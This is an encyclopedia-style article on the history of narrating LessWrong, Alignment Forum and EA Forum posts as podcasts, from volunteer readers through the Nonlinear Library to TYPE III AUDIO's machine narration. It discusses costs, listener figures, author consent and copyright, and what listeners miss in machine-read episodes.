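# Audio narration of LessWrong, Alignment Forum and EA Forum posts

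## Why forum posts are read aloud, and the first volunteer recordings

Since 2021, several small projects have used human readers or synthetic voices to narrate posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. These three linked websites carry much of the public writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The projects release the recordings as podcasts for people who want to follow the forums while driving or washing up.

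### The three forums

LessWrong is the oldest of the three forums. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started it in 2009 as a community blog about clear thinking and seeded it with daily essays now known as the Sequences. The essays drew readers who cared about both reasoning and AI, and according to LessWrong's FAQ, that history explains much of the AI writing on a site about rationality. Anyone can open an account and post on almost any topic. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the site, reported record traffic in December 2025. New content had more than tripled, though much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text.

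The same team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 for a narrower group. Its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, puts the membership at 50 to 100 people, mostly researchers at organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI and their collaborators. Members can post without review. Anyone else can either submit a post or publish it on LessWrong and wait for a member to promote it. Every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong.

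The EA Forum belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism and runs on software built from LessWrong's. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time, so the site covers global poverty, animal welfare and pandemics as well as AI risk. The forum's user guide, in force until 2022, encouraged people to publish unpolished ideas. Its staff is small and shrinking. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, Sarah Cheng (2026) estimated that the equivalent of just over one and a half full-time people worked on the forum in 2026.

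Alignment research appears on forums as well as in journals because, according to the Alignment Forum team, a forum publishes at once, lets readers' votes serve some of the functions of peer review, and gives every piece a link that anyone can share. The team also wanted newcomers to find the field in one place. By Lightcone's account, a newcomer relying on public materials in 2017 either could not learn the subject or needed more than 200 hours, because the main ideas passed between a few researchers in conversation. By 2020, it took 20 to 30 hours of reading. Lightcone was assessing its own work, but it also quotes a measured endorsement from Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who judged that the Alignment Forum had raised the teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

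Readers of all three sites vote posts up or down, and the votes add up to a score called karma. Votes from users who have earned more karma count for more. A high score keeps a post visible for longer, and some later audio projects used a minimum score to decide what to record. A curated post is one that a forum's staff have picked as especially worth reading. LessWrong's moderators choose about three a week and email them to a list that had passed 30,000 subscribers by January 2025. According to LessWrong, more than half of the subscribers typically open the email.

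A podcast feed is a list of audio episodes that podcast apps check automatically. When a publisher uploads a recording to a hosting service, the service adds it to the list, and subscribers' apps pick it up. Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio.

### Long posts, short visits

SEADS (Sharing EA Data Science), a group of data analysts, examined EA Forum traffic from February 2020 to March 2021 and found that the median view lasted 60 seconds, with one person's visits to a post on the same day added together. The forum estimates reading times at about 300 words a minute, according to a reply in *Who sets the read time estimates*, so a minute is enough for the opening paragraphs of a long post. Of the 6,159 posts opened in those 14 months, the median post had 28 views, and the top 5% received around half of all views.

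These numbers don't directly measure how many people finish a post. Some of the one-minute visitors were presumably checking for new comments or had decided the subject didn't interest them. An audio version doesn't help uninterested visitors, but it might help people who wanted to read on and had no time to sit at a screen.

Both projects that started in 2021 presented audio as a way to take in posts while doing other things. David Reinstein's *Reading the EA Forum; audio content* (2021) began from a wish for something to listen to on "long drives/walks/chores". Nonlinear, which launched a text-to-speech podcast called the Nonlinear Library later that year, listed exercise, commuting and housework, and added that some people find listening easier than reading. Such people may choose a post over something less useful because listening feels like less effort. Neither project had data on whether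 people absorb a dense argument while doing something else.

### Audio before 2021

In December 2012, Louie's *LessWrong podcasts* (2012) announced a partnership with Castify, a start-up that paid professional readers to turn blogs into podcasts. The post presented the first recording, of one complete sequence of Yudkowsky's essays, partly as a test of how many people would use such a service. Castify later offered a feed of every newly promoted LessWrong post, and then an audiobook of the Sequences, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which runs for more than 51 hours. Castify did not record five of the essays because, as rick from castify explained, they contained too much mathematics to work aloud. Formulas cause the same problem in technical alignment posts.

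The projects of 2021 mostly looked to other models, though. Nonlinear cited three. The first was the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Many people had listened to its entire back catalogue as they got into effective altruism. The second was the audiobook of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction. The third, and the closest to forum narration, was the podcast of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, formerly Slate Star Codex. One man, Jeremiah, reads Alexander's posts aloud, and the *Astral Codex Ten Podcast* was still coming out in 2026. But a fan who wrote the page *SSC Podcast (and Unsong Audiobook)* found that few of the older posts had been recorded.

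None of these three examples shows that an audience exists for forum posts read aloud. The 80,000 Hours podcast was made as audio from the start, and *Methods of Rationality* is a novel with a plot to keep people listening. Alexander is a single popular essayist, and one narrator can keep up with his steady output. A forum has hundreds of authors, most of them unknown to the listener, and nobody controls how much they write.

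### The EA Forum Podcast

Reinstein worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, but made the recordings on his own initiative. By 29 June 2021, when he posted about them on the EA Forum, he had read five pieces for his podcast, *Found in the Struce*. He read the post and some of the comments and linked pages, adding his own remarks as he went.

Reinstein granted that good text-to-speech software existed, but argued that "a human reading brings more out" and that recording a post himself was probably worth the time if several people wanted to hear it. The narrator also benefits from having to read the post closely, and the extra time is small if he meant to read it anyway.

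Garrett Baker, who posts as D0TheMath, replied the next day that he took in audio more easily than text and offered to record as well. He suggested that they agree on which posts to read and hold each other to it. On 1 July he asked forum users for requests in *Which EA forum posts would you most like narrated?* (2021). Edo Arad proposed the winners of the EA Forum Prize, an award for the site's best posts, and Max Dalton later suggested the introductory readings that forum staff were polishing for newcomers. Baker launched the EA Forum Podcast on 5 July with three posts already recorded. He promised in his announcement, *The EA Forum Podcast is up and running* (2021), to record all the prize winners of the past few months, plus posts that he found interesting or that seemed likely to gain most from being heard. He credited Reinstein with the idea on the podcast's forum page.

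Volunteers signed up through a form, claimed a post in a shared table and recorded it. Someone else, usually Baker, often edited the sound. Baker uploaded the file to Anchor, a hosting service that distributes new podcasts to the main apps. Publishing cost very little. Jamie Harris, who worked on a podcast for the Sentience Institute, told Reinstein that his host charged $12 a month for three hours of audio and $4 for each extra hour. At those prices, the roughly eight hours that the EA Forum Podcast released in July 2021 would have cost $32.

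At least seven people read for Baker's *Effective Altruism Forum Podcast* that month. The posts included pieces on the future of democracy, how to run a reading group, a forecasting contest at a retreat, and the case against fixed "cause areas". None of the podcast's 28 recordings is mainly about AI alignment, although an essay on malevolent leaders touches on the risks of advanced AI in their hands.

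### How many people listened

On 6 July Reinstein reported that the episodes he had recorded had "about 15-20 listens each", though he could not tell how many people had heard a whole episode and how many only a snippet. The count covers his own podcast in its first weeks, not the joint one, which was a day old. He had hardly promoted his own podcast and thought the result was decent enough to continue, but he did not want to spend much on production until an episode drew more than 100 listens.

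In the same discussion, Harris gave a less encouraging figure, though for career advice rather than forum posts. Animal Advocacy Careers, which advises people on careers helping animals, had published three "skills profiles" in July 2020, each as a detailed text, a short text and a recording of Harris reading the short text. In the first month, the detailed versions averaged 62% as many downloads as the short ones, and the audio versions averaged 6%.

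Harris warned that the recordings had been hard to access in that first month. They were still far less popular than the texts after he fixed this, which is the better reason to take the figure seriously. Reinstein asked how many downloads the percentages represented and got no answer in the thread. Arad thought the forum was different because people read it as a stream of new posts, whereas they go to a skills profile for particular information. A podcast suits the forum better. Harris thought a podcast might also reach people who would never have opened the text, and a ratio of listeners to readers doesn't show this. Baker said the figure changed his estimate of how useful the podcast would be, but he went ahead with it.

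The two numbers are consistent, since at Harris's ratio a text with 250 to 330 readers would get 15 to 20 listens. Whether so small an audience justified the work depends on how long a recording takes, and the only guide from the time is rough. In December 2021 Michael Aird, quoted by finm (2021) in *Two Podcast Opportunities*, offered to pay volunteer readers for up to five hours of work per finished hour of audio, though he said he had not checked what a reasonable allowance was. If it did take five hours, an hour-long episode with 20 listeners took 15 minutes of the narrator's time per listen. Reinstein's argument about sharing the cost holds only with a bigger audience or a narrator who enjoys the job.

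### Why the volunteers fell behind

The podcast released 17 recordings in July 2021, one in August and none in September. It released two more in October, two in December and six in the first week of January 2022. One of the January recordings was an earlier reading with the commentary cut out. From August on, Reinstein is the only reader named in any episode. The recordings total about 17 hours over six months.

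The forum grew over the same period. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Forum engagement doubled in the last year* reports 1,140 monthly active users in October 2020 and 1,954 a year later. By the end of March 2021 the forum already held 14,643 posts, too many to record by hand. In the SEADS data, the top 5% of the posts that people opened, about 300 posts, received half the views. Recording only those would have taken more than five years at the volunteers' average pace, while new posts kept arriving. At the pace of July 2021, their best month, it would have taken about 16 months. They averaged just over four posts a week that month, and nobody sustained that pace for a second month. Nonlinear considered human readers before choosing software. It guessed that a serious investment of time and management might yield seven articles a week, which it also thought too few to keep up.

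The volunteer recordings also came out long after the posts. In early July 2021 the most recent Forum Prize was the one for March, so a podcast built on prize winners started three months behind. Most discussion of a post takes place within days of publication. A member of the forum's staff later gave this as a reason why human narration was hard to organise, in the comments on the EA Forum Team's *Announcing: EA Forum Podcast*. Reinstein disagreed, replying that most posts are not urgent and that he would rather people came back to old questions than rushed to answer new ones. His view was reasonable for the essays he liked to read, but a listener who wants to join the discussion needs the recording the same week.

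In late December 2021, finm asked for people to record 14 hours of written conversations that MIRI had just released, along with the winners of a fiction contest. Six people offered to help within eight days, including a trained singer and someone with no recording equipment. There were enough volunteers to read, but nobody had the job of assigning the posts, editing the sound and checking the result.

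Quality depended on the narrator. In one episode, Reinstein invited listeners to laugh at his pronunciation of biological terms. His commentary was a harder problem, because commentary was one reason to have a human narrator. Aird wrote in finm's thread that he found the digressions so off-putting that he preferred the Nonlinear Library's machine voice when both podcasts had covered the same post. Reinstein's reading of an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord also distracted him because the sound jumped between the left and right channels, which Reinstein had intended to separate Ord's words from his own. The next day Reinstein released a version without the remarks, which lasts 22 minutes compared with 61 for the original.

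On 6 January 2022 he published his reading of one of the prize-winning stories. The same day, he wrote in a comment under Baker's announcement that he would pause the podcast. He still preferred human narrators, especially authors reading their own work, but he was not sure that other people preferred his readings to the Nonlinear Library enough to make them worth doing. A listener replied that he did prefer them, and that he had just enjoyed the story.

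That was the last full narration. The feed resumed in September 2022 with a weekly digest that summarised the forum's most popular posts of the week in about half an hour. Zoe Williams of Rethink Priorities wrote it and Coleman Snell read it. In 2021, Peter Barnett had told finm that people were ready to pay for a recording of the MIRI conversations. In October 2025 he found that there was still no good audio version, and made one with AI, giving each speaker a different synthetic voice.

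## The Nonlinear Library, 2021 to 2024

The volunteer podcast was already releasing few episodes when Nonlinear launched its library on 19 October 2021. Nonlinear supports other people's work on reducing existential risks and risks of extreme suffering. Kat Woods, who announced the library, had tried dozens of text-to-speech programs and found them all badly flawed. In *How and why to turn everything into audio* (August 2022), Woods and Ace wrote that the library was built partly because these apps were so poor.

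### How it worked

The apps crashed, lost the listener's place or made the listener choose a new article every few minutes, which is awkward while driving or washing dishes. An ordinary podcast avoids most of these problems because podcast apps already have playlists, adjustable speed and automatic updates.

Each day, the library's software selected the posts that had enough votes. Nonlinear set the threshold at 25 for the EA Forum and 30 for LessWrong, and had none for the Alignment Forum, where few posts appear. It based the thresholds on how often posts came out, how relevant they were to effective altruism, and how good posts tended to be at a given score. A speech service turned the text into audio, and the episode went out on the feed with a short spoken introduction. Charles He, a commenter who had built a similar tool for himself, recognised the voice as "Matthew" from Amazon's speech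 service, Polly, and Woods confirmed it. In his tool, the code that produced the voice was two lines long.

One listener found the Matthew voice virtually indistinguishable from a human, and another found it really unpleasant. Woods did not plan to moderate the narrated posts, except perhaps to remove one that contained clearly dangerous information. Forum users selected the posts through their votes.

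In April 2022 Nonlinear added a separate feed for each forum, which listeners had requested, and three playlists of about 400 of the most upvoted posts of all time. Some highly upvoted posts did not work well as audio. Under the LessWrong version of Nonlinear's announcement, a commenter pointed out that the top four LessWrong posts included a list of textbooks and the preface to Yudkowsky's book, and suggested recording whole sequences of essays instead.

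### What it cost

Nonlinear estimated that a machine-read episode cost about $1 and that one read by a hired remote worker would cost $30 or more. About two years after the launch, a commenter reported that the podcast directory Listen Notes listed 5,791 episodes, or roughly eight a day, whereas the volunteers had made 28 recordings in six months. By Nonlinear's estimates, the library's episodes cost about $5,800 and would have cost about $174,000 or more with hired readers.

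The $1 may cover more than Amazon's fee. In February, DirectedEvolution (2022) proposed much the same project in *Text-to-speechifying the EA Forum*, without knowing that the library existed. Amazon's price calculator gave about $12 a month for reading every new EA Forum post, or 7 cents a post at six posts a day. Nonlinear didn't break down the $1, but it had spent time fixing odd formatting and mispronunciations, and it may have paid for a more expensive grade of voice.

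Nonlinear said the appeal of automation was "passive impact", a term modelled on passive income. The founder puts in effort at the start, and the project keeps doing good with little further work. Human narrators need managing and replacing for as long as a podcast runs. Woods later estimated that software could record the whole LessWrong backlog in two weeks for $6,000, whereas people would need many years and more than a million dollars. The library still needed some upkeep, because listeners kept reporting faults and authors asked for removals. Woods conceded that automated projects tend to decay unless someone maintains them.

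### The argument for impact

Nonlinear argued that research usually has no effect if nobody reads it, and that researchers would rather do more research than publicise their finished work. It illustrated the value of a bigger audience with numbers it called purely hypothetical.

Suppose a researcher spends 100 hours on a report, and each reader in its intended audience generates $1,000 of good. The post gets 500 views. One viewer in five reads to the end, so 100 readers generate $100,000 of good. The researcher then spends an hour sharing links on Facebook and brings in another 100 readers. Finally, 100 people listen to the report while commuting, at almost no cost.

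| | Hours of work | People reached | Impact | Impact per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post alone | 100 | 100 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| With promotion | 101 | 200 | $200,000 | $1,980 |
| With promotion and audio | 101 | 300 | $300,000 | $2,970 |

Nonlinear concluded that the researcher had "nearly tripled" both impact and cost-effectiveness, and the arithmetic is correct. However, half of the increase comes from the Facebook links, and audio alone would have doubled the impact.

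The audio half also rests on two hidden assumptions, which show up when the listeners' contribution is written out in full:

listeners × share who would not have read the post × benefit relative to a reader × $1,000

Nonlinear credited its 100 listeners with the full $100,000. This sets both middle terms to 1, which assumes that none of the listeners would otherwise have read the report and that each benefits as much from hearing it as a reader does from reading it. If half would have read it anyway, and a listener gets half the benefit, the contribution falls to 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $25,000.

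Even $25,000 could be too high, because the formula assumes that people who would have read the post lose nothing when an audio version appears. They may all listen instead of reading. If *s* is the share of listeners who would not have read the post, and *b* is the benefit of listening relative to reading, then new listeners add *s* × *b* per listener and former readers lose (1 − *s*) × (1 − *b*). The net gain is *s* + *b* − 1, which is zero if *s* and *b* are both one half.

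Nobody measured how much of the listening was new exposure to the posts and how much replaced reading. One listener said the library had replaced almost all their "more vapid listening", which suggests new exposure. Another commented under Nonlinear's LessWrong announcement that it was their preferred way to keep up with the site, which sounds more like a substitute for reading.

A LessWrong commenter thought $1,000 per reader was high, but the recordings were so cheap that this figure matters less than it seems. Reinstein reported at most 20 listeners for his early episodes. If both middle terms are a half and nobody gives up reading, 20 listeners are worth five readers. A $1 episode then covers its cost if one reading is worth 20 cents, and a $30 episode does if one reading is worth $6.

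Nonlinear also argued that raising the whole EA Forum's readership by 1% would probably do more than one researcher raising their own by 50%. If all reading is equally valuable, this is true of any author with less than 2% of the forum's readership, which must be nearly everyone. And since a small part of all research does most of the good and nobody can reliably pick it out beforehand, a project that covers almost everything will probably include it. The vote threshold weakens this last argument, because the library skipped any important post that voters had overlooked, and such a post would gain the most from a new audience.

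### Papers on demand

A commenter called eca had been thinking about a similar tool for a different reason. eca argued that if a few people do a large share of the valuable work in a field, their time is worth far more than average, and so is anything that improves their decisions. eca therefore thought a narration project should find out what the best AI safety researchers wish they had time to hear, and guessed that this would be quite different from forum posts and would include many academic papers.

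eca sketched a website where researchers would choose what to listen to. They would paste in a link, and the site would convert the document to audio and deliver it to their podcast app through a private feed. eca thought that this would also avoid the copyright problem, since other apps that read documents aloud on request seemed to operate freely. The main obstacle was formatting, which speech software handled badly in papers. eca had found this solvable but too annoying for a side project.

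By the measures Nonlinear used, eca's plan would have far fewer listeners but much more value for each. Five researchers valued at $20,000 each would match the 100 commuters. The researchers would presumably request papers they had no time to read, so the share of new exposure should also be high. But a request-based service can't introduce users to posts they have never heard of, and they have to keep supplying links, a chore Woods had built the library to remove. eca considered the two plans compatible and later added that Nonlinear's reasoning was plausibly better.

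### Consent and copyright

Nonlinear converted posts without asking their authors. Anyone who objected could fill in a form to remove one post or exclude all their work. When a commenter asked about consent, Woods replied that a bot converted the posts and that asking each person "just wouldn't feasibly happen". She estimated that more than 99.9% of authors would be thrilled to have a larger audience and that fewer than 0.01% would not. She argued that letting those few opt out left everybody better off.

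An author who had already expressed misgivings replied that the forum had fewer than 10,000 authors, so one objector exceeded 0.01%. This author did not mind audio versions in principle, but wanted to look at any podcast before it broadcast their work and did not want anyone else to decide. Another critic said that removing a recording later does not undo the damage, because copies persist. At launch, deleting a post did not delete its episode, but Woods put this feature on her list of things to add.

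The legal argument was inconclusive. One defender reasoned that only the authors could sue, so Nonlinear only needed to keep them happy. Another organisation had misused one commenter's data on the same reasoning, and that commenter disliked hearing it again. Charles He thought the library might count as fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission, because forum posts earn no money and the authors would lose none. Someone pointed out in reply that the library reproduced entire posts, added no commentary and made it harder for authors to sell their own audio versions. Charles He acknowledged that he could be totally wrong.

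One commenter addressed the copyright question by arguing that a machine reading is a tool for taking in a text, not a derivative work (a new work based on someone else's). The commenter disliked the idea of somebody turning their posts into a podcast, but would happily let readers have a browser extension that read any page aloud equally well. On this view, the library merely gave people early access to such an extension. A human performance would be harder to defend in this way. Stefan Schubert added that such extensions already existed.

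The comparison fits the sound of the narration better than its distribution. An extension reads a page to someone who has opened it, and can't do so once the author takes the page down. Nonlinear published copies under its own name, and they stayed up until someone removed them.

Alex Lawsen questioned whether asking authors for permission was really infeasible, since a program that could collect posts, check their scores and publish recordings could also message each author and wait for a yes. Another commenter replied that they would accidentally ignore at least 20% of such messages. DirectedEvolution suggested a compromise in which the program would message the author a few days ahead and go ahead unless the author objected, so a missed message would not keep the post out.

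The opt-out failed at least once. When Nonlinear announced the playlists in April 2022, an author called Khorton found her posts on Spotify even though she had filled in the opt-out form. Woods apologised and had them removed. She explained that the main feed excluded such authors automatically, but the playlists were a one-off and did not use the same code. She added an opt-out check to the team's template for new channels.

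Khorton had already suggested a lawful solution in the discussion of DirectedEvolution's proposal, which was to change the forum's terms and give authors enough notice to take down their posts. In October 2022, *Changing Licences on the EA Forum* (West, 2022) proposed an open licence for the forum's text and named podcasts as one reason. Several authors objected to applying it to old posts without consent. Others worried about losing control of new posts, such as drafts of academic papers that a journal might later want exclusive rights to.

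*New Forum License* (West, 2022) then announced that everything posted to the EA Forum from 1 December 2022 would carry a Creative Commons Attribution licence. Anyone may copy or adapt such a post, even commercially, if they credit the author and do not imply an endorsement. Older posts kept their previous status unless the author chose to add the licence. Nonlinear therefore did not need to ask authors for permission to narrate new EA Forum posts, and because authors cannot revoke the licence, it was not obliged to let them opt out. The change did not cover LessWrong.

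### What listeners complained about

Listeners asked most often for a link from each episode to the original post, so that they could vote or read the comments. In April 2022, Woods said that the main feed and the playlists lacked links for technical reasons, and that the other feeds had them. In May 2023, Woods confirmed that the main feed still had only the title, author and source. Nonlinear's LessWrong feed continued to have links in September 2024.

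One listener, who had become "surprisingly dependent" on the feed, noticed that it included only a small portion of the EA Forum posts above the threshold. It had also missed some of the MIRI conversations, which finm wanted volunteers to record. Some episodes lasted 22 seconds and contained only the introduction and closing message.

The voice ran headings and quotations into the surrounding text, so a listener could not easily tell where a section began or whose words they were hearing. Charles He noted that Polly accepts simple marks in the text for pauses and emphasis, and that pauses would be a small change to add. The voice also pronounced "EA" as something like "eeeyahhh".

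Woods considered leaving out posts with many images or numbers, or opening them with a warning. If the library ever filtered out such posts, it missed at least one, a catalogue of "glitch tokens", which are rare fragments of text in the vocabulary of the language model GPT-2. Much of the post is a table of code numbers and strings such as "externalToEVAOnly". The episode, released on 22 September 2024, lasts 2 hours and 50 minutes.

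### The closure

Four days later, The Nonlinear Library announced in a one-minute episode that it would publish nothing more, because listeners could now get the same posts from the forums' official audio channels. It also explained how to find those channels.

By that standard, Nonlinear could have closed much of its EA Forum coverage earlier. In December 2022, the forum's staff wrote in *Announcing EA Forum Podcast* that they hoped to develop better AI narration with Nonlinear. They instead built it with TYPE III AUDIO, and *Announcement* (peterhartree, Walker and colleagues, 2023) introduced it in May 2023 as "Nonlinear Library 2.0", with links and spoken cues for headings. One of the new feeds carried every new post with more than 30 karma, so among new posts, Nonlinear's lower threshold added only those that scored between 25 and 30. The official service began as a pilot of a few weeks,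 which was a good reason to keep the library running at first, but the two overlapped for almost 16 months.

The closing episode credited the library with thousands of episodes and "a ton of passive impact", but gave no audience figures. Nonlinear does not appear to have published any download numbers. In 2022 a LessWrong author commented on Nonlinear's announcement to ask for listening statistics, in order to compare how different posts did in audio. Podcast directories mostly count episodes. One listed 2,558 in The Nonlinear Library's EA Forum feed, apparently in early 2024. In April 2024 another directory's page for the library showed 25 plays of the EA Forum playlist, which had 438 episodes, but such a count would miss anyone listening in another app. Without download figures, nobody outside Nonlinear can estimate the number of listeners, which is the first term in the formula.

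## The LessWrong Curated podcast and TYPE III AUDIO

The LessWrong Curated podcast launched on 22 June 2022, according to LessWrong's *Audio* index. The Nonlinear Library was already converting LessWrong posts to audio every day, but the site's own podcast had a human narrator, Perrin Walker, who posts as Solenoid Entity. LessWrong curated about three posts a week, few enough for one person to narrate. Walker had edited the Slate Star Codex podcast for five years and had taken over from Jeremiah as its narrator in 2020. The first five episodes were ready about a week after LessWrong approached him.

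In October 2022 Walker joined TYPE III AUDIO, a new company led by Peter Hartree that narrates writing for clients. Walker and Hartree had already worked with an audio engineer and a quality checker on Radio Bostrom, a podcast of papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. TYPE III AUDIO's *Thanks for tuning in* set out plans for more than 500 hours of human narration in the company's first year and thousands of hours of machine narration. The company also planned to let listeners submit any web address and receive the narration on a private feed, which is close to the service eca had sketched.

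### The first quarter

TYPE III AUDIO's *Review of Q4* reports that by the end of December the company had released 52 human-read episodes, totaling 31.5 hours, with more than 40,000 downloads. A download is one request for an episode's audio file. Many podcast apps send this request automatically when an episode comes out, so a download doesn't show that anyone listened.

The average was about 770 downloads an episode, compared with the 15 to 20 listens Reinstein had reported for his early recordings. The average includes audio other than forum posts, because the company had five clients (LessWrong, the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours, the writer Joe Carlsmith and the podcaster Joseph Walker), and the review doesn't give separate figures for each.

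To get from downloads to hours of listening, the company assumed that an episode lasts half an hour and that people hear half of the downloaded episodes in full:

40,000 downloads × 0.5 hours × 0.5 = 10,000 hours

It marked the last number as "pretty uncertain", and in September 2023 it cut the estimate to 5,000 hours without giving a reason. If the other terms stayed the same, the new figure means people heard a quarter of the episodes.

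The 52 episodes averaged 36 minutes, which would raise the first estimate to about 12,100 hours. The share that people heard is a guess, and it affects the total far more, from 2,000 hours at 10% to 15,000 at 75%. The formula also counts someone who stops halfway as not having listened. A better last term would be the average fraction of an episode that people play, which some podcast apps measure for their own users.

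Even the low figures compare well with the volunteers' results. The company estimated that reading and editing usually take three to six hours per finished hour of audio, so the 31.5 hours took roughly 95 to 190 hours of work, or 9 to 17 seconds per download. A volunteer with 20 listeners spent about 15 minutes per listen. But at its first-quarter pace, the company would have recorded 126 hours in a year, a quarter of its target. Staff spent only about a fifth of their time in those three months on work for clients, and much of the rest on hiring and building software to narrate posts by machine.

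### From web page to episode

When someone opens a page with the company's audio player, the player looks up the page's address in a database of narrations. If it finds none, it orders a new narration, as TYPE III AUDIO's *Audio embed player* explains. The software extracts the text from the page and applies automatic rewriting rules. In the original design, the rewritten script went into a Google Doc for a person to check before a speech service read it.

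Most of the rules replace something a reader would see. The software adds short spoken notes to announce headings, lists and images. It reads image captions and alt text, the description an author can attach to an image for people who can't see it. In the first weeks of the EA Forum service, it skipped alt text because the developers had written the code but forgotten to release it. The software leaves out long web addresses and academic citations.

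Other rules deal with pronunciation. The software reads acronyms letter by letter unless its database has a different entry, and it usually changes a slash to "or". TYPE III AUDIO's *AI narration* compares the result with the Nonlinear Library, whose voice ignored the slash in "DURC/ePPP research" and ran the two acronyms together.

Mathematics and code are harder to narrate. Authors type formulas in LaTeX notation, and the software reads out only some simple ones. It replaces blocks of code with a spoken placeholder. The episode's description links to the original post.

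The rules caused some errors at first. In the narration of the post by peterhartree and colleagues announcing the LessWrong service, the voice said "That's the end of that list" where there had been no list, and mispronounced "LaTeX" right after saying that it could handle specialist terms. In a post about GPT-2 with several code blocks in a row, listeners heard the placeholder repeatedly. The developers asked listeners to report such errors through a feedback button and promised a fix for the code blocks within a week.

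Authors can now use the tags in TYPE III AUDIO's *Narration markup* to have the voice read a table or collapsed box that it might otherwise skip, leave out a passage such as an invitation to subscribe, or add a sentence that only listeners hear, such as a description of a chart. This takes extra work, however, and Nonlinear had wanted automation partly so that authors would not have to do any.

### What a listener still misses

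The software often omits footnotes and gives the number omitted in the episode description, although the 2023 announcements promised that it would handle them gracefully. On LessWrong's feed of posts with at least 30 karma, a nine-minute episode from May 2026 about estimating a neural network's average output without running it omits 18 footnotes. Three of the 11 episodes on the site's more selective feed between 16 and 22 November 2026 also omit footnotes, though none omits more than six. Writers on these forums often put caveats and exceptions in footnotes, so a listener may hear a more confident argument than the author wrote.

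Some posts hardly work as audio. One on LessWrong's feed in November 2025, about why matrices can represent linear functions, opens with a warning that it contains 98 uses of LaTeX and "may be difficult to follow". Castify had refused to record five of Yudkowsky's essays for this reason. The software produces the episode anyway, and listeners can decide whether to play it, which seems reasonable when an episode costs so little.

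Charts and screenshots are a more common problem, because they turn up in posts on every subject. A proposal from November 2026 for slowing AI development has 14 charts, tables and diagrams, and encourages people to use the website, where the graphs are interactive. Apple Podcasts and Spotify don't show images in episode descriptions. On LessWrong's Curated & Popular feed that month, several image descriptions stop at "Bar graph titled", just before the title. In an essay that traces a rumour through a series of tweets, the image descriptions give the account name but break off before the tweet. One 47-minute episode was published with a blank title.

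Narrations can also fall out of date. Soon after the LessWrong announcement, a commenter noticed that Walker "will continue narrating most curated posts" according to the text, but only "selected" ones according to the audio. The commenter worried about an essay whose author later adds that everything in it is wrong. Walker replied that the team could redo a narration on request and was working on software to detect significant changes. Even if that works, someone who has already heard the episode won't know about the correction.

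Listeners don't hear the comments either. When the official EA Forum podcast launched in December 2022, Reinstein welcomed it but asked for at least some threads to be read out, since the discussion under a post is often more valuable than the post. One of the podcast's makers agreed and wanted to experiment immediately. The maker said they had already suggested recording some replies to an essay by Michael Nielsen, but had lost track of the idea. None of the descriptions of the 11 episodes from November 2026 mentions comments. Leaving comments out is a loss for alignment posts, where readers' responses serve partly as peer review.

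### What the speech costs

In the 2023 discussion, one of the developers said that Microsoft's Azure speech service cost $16 per million characters and that ElevenLabs, a start-up with more natural voices, cost $180. A million characters is roughly 200,000 words, or about 22 hours of audio at roughly 9,000 words an hour, so an hour costs 72 cents with Azure and $8.10 with ElevenLabs. The developer rounded these to $1 and $10. Five characters a word is low for English, and with six, counting the space, the costs are 86 cents and $9.72, which are closer to the rounded figures.

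ElevenLabs has become much cheaper since then. In November 2026 it charged $80 per million characters for its newest voice model and $40 for a faster version. Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech pricing* lists its Chirp 3 HD voices at $30. SpeechifyAI, a rival company, gives Azure's price as $15, almost the same as in 2023. The table converts these prices using the developer's original figures.

| Service | Price per million characters | Cost per hour of audio |
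|---|---|---|
| Azure, 2023 | $16 | $0.72 |
| ElevenLabs, 2023 | $180 | $8.10 |
| Azure, 2026 | $15 | $0.68 |
| Google Chirp 3 HD, 2026 | $30 | $1.35 |
| ElevenLabs v4 Turbo, 2026 | $40 | $1.80 |
| ElevenLabs v4, 2026 | $80 | $3.60 |

The gap between the two services has narrowed from about eleven times to about five, or less than three for the faster ElevenLabs model.

Generating the speech was probably never the main expense. The EA Forum's busier feed carried about four episodes a day in 2023. If they averaged 20 minutes, a year of episodes would have cost about $350 with Azure or $3,900 with ElevenLabs. People also have to check the output. When a commenter suggested alternating between several voices, Hartree's team said that each Azure voice behaved somewhat differently, so using several would raise the cost of quality assurance quite a lot.

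### From human to machine reading

The official EA Forum podcast began with human narrators. Its first episodes included curated posts, such as Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case", and winners of a contest for criticism of effective altruism. When a listener asked how to find only the human narrations, a member of the forum's staff replied that the plan was to switch entirely to AI soon, unless feedback showed that users much preferred human narrators. The forum could have AI read every post for the price of having professionals read a few posts a week. The staff member also expected AI voices to keep improving.

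In his reply to the EA Forum Team, Reinstein argued that the forum should have machine narration of everything and also host readings by volunteers, since people seemed willing to record for free. People had been willing in 2021 too, but they stopped within months. With machine narration, though, volunteer readings would be an extra, and listeners would still have audio during gaps between them.

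The machine narration service came to LessWrong on 20 July 2023, about two months after the EA Forum, and again began with a pilot of a few weeks that covered every new post. Each forum had two feeds, one for curated posts and those with more than 125 karma, and one for all posts above 30 karma. Most of the EA Forum podcast's subscribers were on a feed called "All audio", and peterhartree and colleagues doubted that these subscribers wanted four episodes a day, so they renamed that feed "Curated & Popular" and started a new "All audio" feed for anyone who did.

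LessWrong put the machine readings into the existing podcast, and some listeners were unhappy. One wrote that the quality had fallen dramatically as of 28 July, missed Walker's careful descriptions of images, and asked for the machine episodes to go elsewhere. A LessWrong staff member agreed that human and machine readings should be separate podcasts, but said that money was tighter and that a custom reading of every curated post no longer seemed clearly worth it. Another listener, whose only regular contact with LessWrong was the podcast, found the machine's emphasis so unnatural that the essays became confusing. They skipped those episodes and lost contact with the site, then activated their account some months later just to ask what was going on.

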